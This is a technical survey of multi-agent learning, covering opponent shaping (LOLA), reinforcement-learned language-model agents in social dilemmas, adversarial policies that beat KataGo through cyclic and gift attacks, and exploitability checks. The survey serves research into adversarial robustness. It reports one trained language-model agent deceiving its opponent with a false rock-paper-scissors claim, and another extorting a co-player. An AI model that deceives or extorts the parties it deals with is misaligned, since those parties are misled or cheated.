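An independent learner in player 1's place lowers both $a$ and $r$, since each adds to its loss. The new term has no effect on $a$, because $a$ doesn't affect player 2's gradient, but it raises $r$ at a rate proportional to $2\eta(2-r)$, against a downward pull of $y$. Starting from $r=0$ and $y=\tfrac12$, responsiveness therefore grows if $\eta$ is above $\tfrac18$. Once $r$ passes $\tfrac12$, player 2 lowers its own loss by cooperating more. So player 1 cooperates less unconditionally and reciprocates player 2's cooperation more, roughly as in tit-for-tat.

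In the full game, Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind:

| | Average loss per round | Tit-for-tat score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners, exact gradients | 1.98 | 20.8% |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 1.06 | 81.0% |
| Independent learners, sampled gradients | 1.98 | 20.0% |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 1.17 | 66.4% |

The losses are clearer evidence than the score, and they indicate that nearly all independent pairs ended in mutual defection. The score can't be the share of runs that ended in cooperation, because if a fifth of the independent pairs had cooperated and the rest had defected, their average loss would have been about 1.8.

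A self-interested player would also choose LOLA over independent learning. Switching to LOLA lowers a player's loss from 1.99 to 1.28 against an independent learner, and from 1.54 to 1.04 against a LOLA learner. A more elaborate version, which assumes that the opponent uses LOLA, had a loss of 1.17 against LOLA, worse than the 1.04 for LOLA itself. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent that searches globally could exploit LOLA.

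LOLA needs the opponent's parameters, or a model of them fitted to the opponent's behaviour. In the Coin Game, two small networks move around a grid picking up coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA players picked up were their own colour, or around 60% when they used fitted models. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

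### LOLA moves the critical points

The extra term in LOLA contains $\nabla_2\ell_1$, the effect of player 2's parameters on player 1's loss, which need not be zero at a critical point. LOLA players can therefore walk away from an equilibrium and settle somewhere that is not even a critical point. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a small game in which both players suffer for it. Two riders face opposite ways on a tandem, and each prefers to pedal forwards:

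$$\ell_1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad \ell_2=(x+y)^2-2y.$$

Every profile with $x+y=1$ is a global equilibrium, and at each of them the two losses sum to zero. LOLA instead converges to

$$x+y=\frac{1-2\eta}{1-4\eta},$$

which is above 1 for every $\eta$ below $\tfrac14$. (With a larger $\eta$ it doesn't converge.) At $\eta=0.1$ the sum is $\tfrac43$ and the average loss is $\tfrac49$. Each rider pedals too hard because it expects the other to give way. *COLA* (2022) traces such "arrogant" behaviour to a mistaken assumption: each LOLA player models the other as an independent learner, when in fact the other is also trying to steer.

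Letcher and colleagues address this by weakening the steering term when it does harm. They start from a rule called LookAhead, in which each player anticipates the other's next step but doesn't try to influence it. LookAhead leaves every critical point in place, but its players mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. **Stable opponent shaping** adds the steering term back with a weight $p$ between 0 and 1, recalculated at every step. The weight must be small enough that the update still points broadly the same way as LookAhead's, and it shrinks to $\|\xi\|^2$ near a critical point.

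With small enough steps, the method provably converges to stable fixed points (as Letcher and colleagues define them elsewhere) when it starts near them, and it locally avoids strict saddles. Letcher's impossibility theorem still applies to it. In the tandem game it reached an average loss of 0. In 300 runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma it did as well as LOLA, with losses close to 1, while independent learners, consensus optimisation and the symplectic adjustment mostly defected.

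The evidence that the method selects the better equilibrium is experimental. The convergence theorem doesn't explain this result, because it requires an invertible $J$, and $J$ isn't invertible at either equilibrium of the dilemma, where some of the probabilities have no effect. Local convergence also doesn't favour tit-for-tat over defection.

Shcherbinin and colleagues answer the same objection by steering only early in training. This helps the learners enter the region that leads to a good equilibrium, and ordinary policy gradient then takes them to it. Their method looks several of the other player's updates ahead. Methods that took the other player's learning into account reached cooperation in 32–37% of runs, against 8% without it. Anticipating only one's own future learning gave no improvement. In a separate coordination game, switching the correction off barely changed the success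 rate (42.5% against 41.25%), so the displacement that worries theorists may be minor in practice.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models have already been trained on text about cooperation, and developers have trained many of them to be helpful, so they don't start from random probabilities. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this earlier training prevents the drift to defection. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, pairing each model with copies of itself and training each agent to maximize its own reward. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves. In each round, players scored 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0. In the other two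 games, players divided items they valued differently, and in one of these games they exchanged messages first.

Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them at first earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but their earnings then fell to that level. In the game with messages, the agents told each other honestly how much they valued the coins, and then each demanded all of them. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found the same result with two copies of a small Gemma model that learned independently. Both earned exactly 1.00 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection.

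The fixed length of these games complicates the comparison. If players know which round is last, they should defect in it, and therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the start, so defection is the only equilibrium outcome. The fixed length probably didn't drive the results, though, because the independent learners in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment saw only the last pair of moves and couldn't count rounds, and Piche and colleagues found no difference between fixed and random lengths.

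LOLA is impractical at this scale, because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues used a cheaper relative, **Advantage Alignment**. A player's advantage $A_t$ is how much better its return was from round $t$ onwards than a baseline. Ordinary training reinforces player 1's move in proportion to $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

$$A^1_t+\beta\,\delta\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\delta^{\,t-k}A^1_k,$$

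where $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. If recent rounds went well for player 1, the sum is positive and the rule reinforces moves that also help player 2. If they went badly, it reinforces moves that hurt player 2. Training therefore needs the other player's rewards, but the finished model doesn't.

An ablation on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters isolates the effect of the term. The figures are average rewards over three training runs, per player and round:

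| Game | Without the term | With it | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.0 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Dividing items, no messages | 83.5 | 111.4 | about 128 |
| Dividing coins, with messages | 29.0 | 41.3 | about 50 |

The method isn't reliable yet. In each of the two division games, two of eight runs still ended with greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to an Olmo model, all three runs ended up producing malformed text.

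Steering can also benefit only one player. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a "shaper" that updated its parameters once for every five updates by its opponent and saw a running count of past outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10. This isn't an equilibrium, since the opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting. It probably didn't learn to because the gradient was again flat. A model that almost always cooperates almost never tries defection, so it gets little evidence that defection would earn more. The same method helped both players in a stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. Nine in ten independent pairs hunted hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, every pair hunted stags and both players earned 3.96.

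In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied how such self-interested steering can end in cooperation. They explain that an agent does best against an independent learner by extorting it, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

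In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got this effect from ordinary reinforcement learning with small sequence models instead of language models. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a random policy defined by five probabilities, without being told which it was facing. To do well, it had to work out its partner's policy during the game and adapt, which made it open to extortion. These agents learned to cooperate, while agents that trained only against each other or knew from the start whom they were facing defected.

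Ordinary training can also shift a language model's starting policy. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of models before and after fine-tuning that was not specific to these dilemmas. They had copies of each model play 200 rounds of several games and varied how many past rounds the players could see. Increasing that number from two to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the original models, 8 points after training on demonstrations, and 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards. A model's cooperative answers to one-off questions are therefore weak evidence of the policy it would start from if trained further in a repeated game.

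Cooperation between copies is also weak evidence of an equilibrium. Piche and colleagues trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards in the coin game. When paired with each other, these agents earned 49.9 each, nearly the maximum. Against a greedy agent they earned 17.5, while the greedy agent earned 50.6. The greedy agent gained less than 1 point by deviating, and its partner lost more than 32. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment conceded much less to the greedy agent, earning 26.2 to its 30.0.

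A stricter test is to freeze one agent and train another to beat it. Piche and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that they ran with little reasoning, and the new agent learned to cheat. A round of rock-paper-scissors decided who valued the coins more. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, on average across eight runs. This is consistent with cooperation being the best reply, but a training run can also miss a profitable deviation.

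## Go programs trained by self-play: deviations that training did not find

Researchers can test any trained strategy by freezing the agent that plays it and training another agent to beat it. When they did this with KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, the new agent beat KataGo almost every time but lost to beginners.

### Estimating exploitability

Exploitability, the total that players could gain by switching to their best replies, is zero exactly at a global Nash equilibrium. Some researchers divide the total by the number of players. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current losses cancel, so the total depends only on how well each best reply does.

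A computer can find best replies exactly in small games, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this by linear programming. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) describe the exact calculation as barely feasible for a two-player version of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has about $10^{170}$, so they train a reply instead. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary single-learner problem, which any reinforcement learning method can be used to tackle.

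The trained reply's gain is only a lower bound on the largest possible gain, because another strategy may do better. The single-learner problem usually isn't convex either, so the search for a reply can stop at a local optimum. In the two-well game, for example, a gradient search that starts from player 1's current strategy finds no gain, although a jump to the other well gains 0.39.

Timbers and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain a trained reply misses in games where they knew the exact answer. In a simplified form of no-limit poker, their trained reply achieved 98.9% of the possible gain against a player that acts at random, but 69% against one that always calls. An older method built on poker knowledge achieved 64.6% against the random player and 99.1% against the one that always calls. Each method gives a lower bound on the possible gain, so one can run both and keep the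 higher result.

An estimate of exploitability can fall either because a program has become less exploitable or because its weaknesses have become harder to find. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained against it earned less and less as its own training went on, and either explanation could apply.

Exploitability is also a poor measure of ordinary playing strength. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning reply.

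### The attack on KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores before each move. KataGo trains by playing against itself, and gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the winner and the moves the search selected.

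Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it, starting from random weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It also used tree search. A normal search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way as the searcher, so the researchers changed it to use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They could run that network on any position but didn't use its weights directly.

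A randomly initialized network loses every game against a strong opponent and learns little from the losses. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary against an early version of KataGo first. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger version, and later to more search.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory and tricked KataGo into passing too early. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, those stones stay on the board and the territory around them doesn't count. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, this adversary lost every game.

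They repeated the attack on the modified program. The second adversary used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and it also beat the original program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

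The adversary wins with a "cyclic attack". It gets KataGo to build a group of stones in a closed ring, then slowly surrounds and captures the group, which a person who has played for a few months could save. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

More search helps only up to a point. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits for five positions in which it had one last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

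The adversary is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, though it had to use a model of KataGo to predict its human opponents' moves, which may have hurt it a little. Another researcher, an expert player, learned the attack from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on that server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat anyone.

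These results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If each side plays Black half the time, two copies of KataGo each win half their games. A player that switches from KataGo to the adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so its win rate rises by about 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Self-play therefore ended very far from a global equilibrium. Some exploitability was expected in a game as complex as Go, but not a nearly maximal gain by such a weak player.

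A low estimate can be misleading if the adversary's training stops too early. After 220 million training steps, the adversary used a different attack, which worked well without search but won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Someone who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that search made KataGo safe. The adversary began to win consistently against strong search only near 500 million steps.

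### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer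 had suggested that convolution might cause the weakness.

New adversaries beat all three:

| Defended program | Best new adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The table can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the transformer was a weaker player to begin with.

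Each defence worked against attacks it had already encountered. After the arms race, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits. With more search, at 4,096 visits, it won only 4%. To a human, the new cyclic attacks look like minor variations on the old one.

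Tseng and colleagues found a new kind of attack, the "gift" attack, by starting from an early version of the adversary that did not yet use cyclic attacks. It beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

In the arms race, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained on, but the round-nine adversary beat all those versions, even at high search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had stopped at local optima, and that those versions of KataGo had been no more robust than the last.

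All of these tests used networks from May 2024 or earlier. KataGo's volunteers have since moved to larger networks, most recently in April 2026, so the win rates above may not apply to the current program.

Two reports from the summer of 2026 are indirectly relevant. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July. Shin started two stones ahead and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He won the second game by protecting his lead with solid play, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The match doesn't show whether KataGo can be exploited in a normal game, since a large enough head start lets a weaker player win. In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by playing in a deliberately foolish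 way, even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim matches the earlier experiments, but he gave no results against a particular program.

### Was KataGo at a local equilibrium?

Tseng and colleagues conjecture that self-play may get stuck in "local equilibria", because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore. They proposed this after the transformer experiment indicated that convolution was probably not the cause. Nobody has verified the conjecture, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

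KataGo's network learns to imitate its search, which can select moves that the network alone would rarely play. This isn't gradient descent on KataGo's own chance of losing, so training may converge to a point that isn't a critical point of the game. Training had probably not converged anyway, since KataGo was still being trained and later networks were stronger.

A test for a local equilibrium would check whether small changes to KataGo's weights could beat the current KataGo. The adversary was trained from random weights and plays in a completely different style, so it is not a small change. It rules out a global equilibrium but doesn't show whether KataGo is at a local one.

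A simpler explanation is that KataGo has trained on too few of these positions. Rings of stones are very rare in normal games, so errors in judging them hardly affect the results of self-play, and the training signal for correcting them is weak. Similarly, the loss in the prisoner's dilemma was nearly flat in the probabilities that applied only after rare outcomes. If this is right, KataGo could be in a nearly flat region instead of a well. Starting a small share of training games from cyclic positions quickly fixed its weakness to the known attack, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out the other.

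### Auctions, where one can check every bid

In some games, a learned strategy can be checked against practically all alternatives. One example is a sealed-bid auction for one item, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder knows its own value for the item but only the probability distribution of the others' values. A strategy is a function from values to bids. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, no bidder can raise its average payoff by using a different function.

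Bichler and colleagues introduced Neural Pseudogradient Ascent for such games in 2021. Each bidder's function is a small neural network. Ordinary gradients fail because the payoff jumps when a slightly higher bid turns a loser into a winner. The method makes random changes to the network's weights, compares the resulting payoffs, and moves towards the changes that did better. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) reports that the method converges to approximate equilibria in standard test auctions, including some where bidders compete for bundles of items. It also proves convergence under an additional condition.

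To check the result, one can fix the other bidders' learned functions and draw a large sample of their bids. For each value the remaining bidder might have, one then tries every bid on a fine grid and compares the best average payoff with the learned bid's average payoff. The difference is the utility loss, and its average over values is that bidder's contribution to exploitability.

The check is feasible because the bidder makes one decision and the best bid for each value can be found separately. Rounding the best bid up to the next point on a grid with spacing $h$ never lowers the chance of winning and raises the price by at most $h$, so the grid understates the gain by at most $h$. Apart from sampling error, the check therefore gives an upper bound on exploitability, which no trained adversary can provide.

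A case with two bidders, whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, shows how small the losses can be. In equilibrium both bid half their value. Suppose that training leaves both bidding $\beta$ times their value, with $\beta$ slightly above one half. Against such an opponent, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/\beta$, so a bidder with value $v$ expects a payoff of $(v-b)\,b/\beta$. The best bid is still $v/2$, and switching to it gains on average

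$$\frac{(2\beta-1)^2}{12\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.52$ this is about 0.00026, and the average payoff is 0.16, so bidding 4% too much reduces a bidder's payoff by only 0.16%.

The check takes much more computation when a bidder must name several prices at once. A grid of 1,000 prices for each of three bundles has a billion combinations. If the bidders' values are correlated, the others' bids must also be sampled separately for each value that the bidder might have. In those auctions, *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* instead measures the loss against opponents who play the known equilibrium, and finds it low enough to assume convergence. This test is weaker because a strategy can do well against equilibrium opponents and still be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent at equilibrium, but loses every game to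 one who always chooses paper.

A successor method avoids most of the checking. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) restricts values and bids to finite lists and learns, for each value, the probability of making each bid. The expected payoff is linear in these probabilities, so if no small change helps a bidder, no larger change will either. If the gradient method converges, it has therefore found an equilibrium of the simplified auction. The method solves symmetric auctions in seconds, but its accuracy depends on how finely the lists are spaced.

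### Searching beyond small changes

For games like Go, no grid is fine enough, and researchers have to look for distant improvements in other ways.

The easiest way to look for a better reply is to train replies from many starting points and keep the best. If each start has probability $p$ of leading to the best reply, $k$ independent starts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.05$, 59 starts are enough for a 95% chance of success. But $p$ is unknown and may be extremely small in a large network, so failing to find a better reply doesn't show that none exists. Each additional start can only raise the lower bound on the gain from deviating. The choice of start also matters, as the gift attack shows. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an adversary that had not yet learned cyclic attacks.

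**Double oracle** gives an actual guarantee in finite two-player zero-sum games. Each player has a short list of pure strategies. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Find a mixed equilibrium of the game restricted to the two lists, by linear programming.
2. For each player, find a best reply to the other's mixture among *all* strategies in the full game.
3. Add these replies to the lists, and stop if neither is new.

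Suppose that both players begin rock-paper-scissors with rock as their only move. The best reply is paper, so both add it. In this restricted game both now play paper, and the best reply is scissors, so both add that too. With all three moves available, each player in equilibrium chooses each move with probability one third, and neither can do better by switching to another strategy.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that when the algorithm stops, its mixtures are a global equilibrium of the full game, because no strategy in the full game gains against them. The algorithm must eventually stop, since each round adds at least one strategy and there are finitely many. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) notes that it often finishes early but must add every pure strategy in the worst case, and *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves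 that the number of rounds can be exponential.

**Policy-space response oracles** (PSRO) extend the idea to large games by using reinforcement learning to find the replies. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) describes how to estimate the payoff table by playing the listed strategies against each other. The mixtures are still an equilibrium among the listed strategies, up to sampling error. With 1,000 games per pair, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points.

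The guarantee for the full game no longer holds, because if the trained reply gains $g$ and falls short of the best reply by $\eta$, a player could gain $g+\eta$. The algorithm stops when $g$ is close to zero, but the run does not show how large $\eta$ is. With a proven upper bound on $\eta$, the result would be an approximate global equilibrium. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that reinforcement learning provides no such bound, especially in complex tasks.

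Experiments suggest that $\eta$ can be large. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several training methods in a two-player game by freezing each trained policy and training an exploiter against it. Against independently trained policies, the exploiter succeeded 96% of the time from one side and 91% from the other. Against policies from league training, in which learners play a growing population that includes specialised exploiters, it succeeded 94% of the time from both sides. PSRO and league training made most policies somewhat harder to exploit, but the exploiter eventually beat every policy more than half the time.

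Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest PSRO as a defence for Go, but neither tried it. Like PSRO, the arms race accumulated attacks, but KataGo trained mainly against itself and the latest adversary, without computing an equilibrium mixture over all of them. Finding new attacks was also the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

*ApproxED* (2023) trains on continuous games by using exploitability as the loss. It estimates exploitability with either a network that learns to output best replies or a set of candidate replies for each player. In its tests, both versions found better approximate equilibria than earlier methods, which often cycled or diverged. If the best replies were exact, an exploitability of zero would prove that the profile is a global equilibrium. But learned replies can miss the best deviation, so the method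 minimizes an underestimate, which can reach zero while a player could still gain a lot by deviating. Exploitability also may not be convex, so the descent can stop at a local minimum above zero.

Mixing strategies can also protect against a global deviation, but only if the strategies don't share the weakness it exploits. The adversary trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, without further training. If a defender chose between the two programs at random before each game, that adversary would win about 52% of the time instead of 97%. But an adversary trained against the mixture could probably do much better, because the human expert beat both programs with the same kind of attack.
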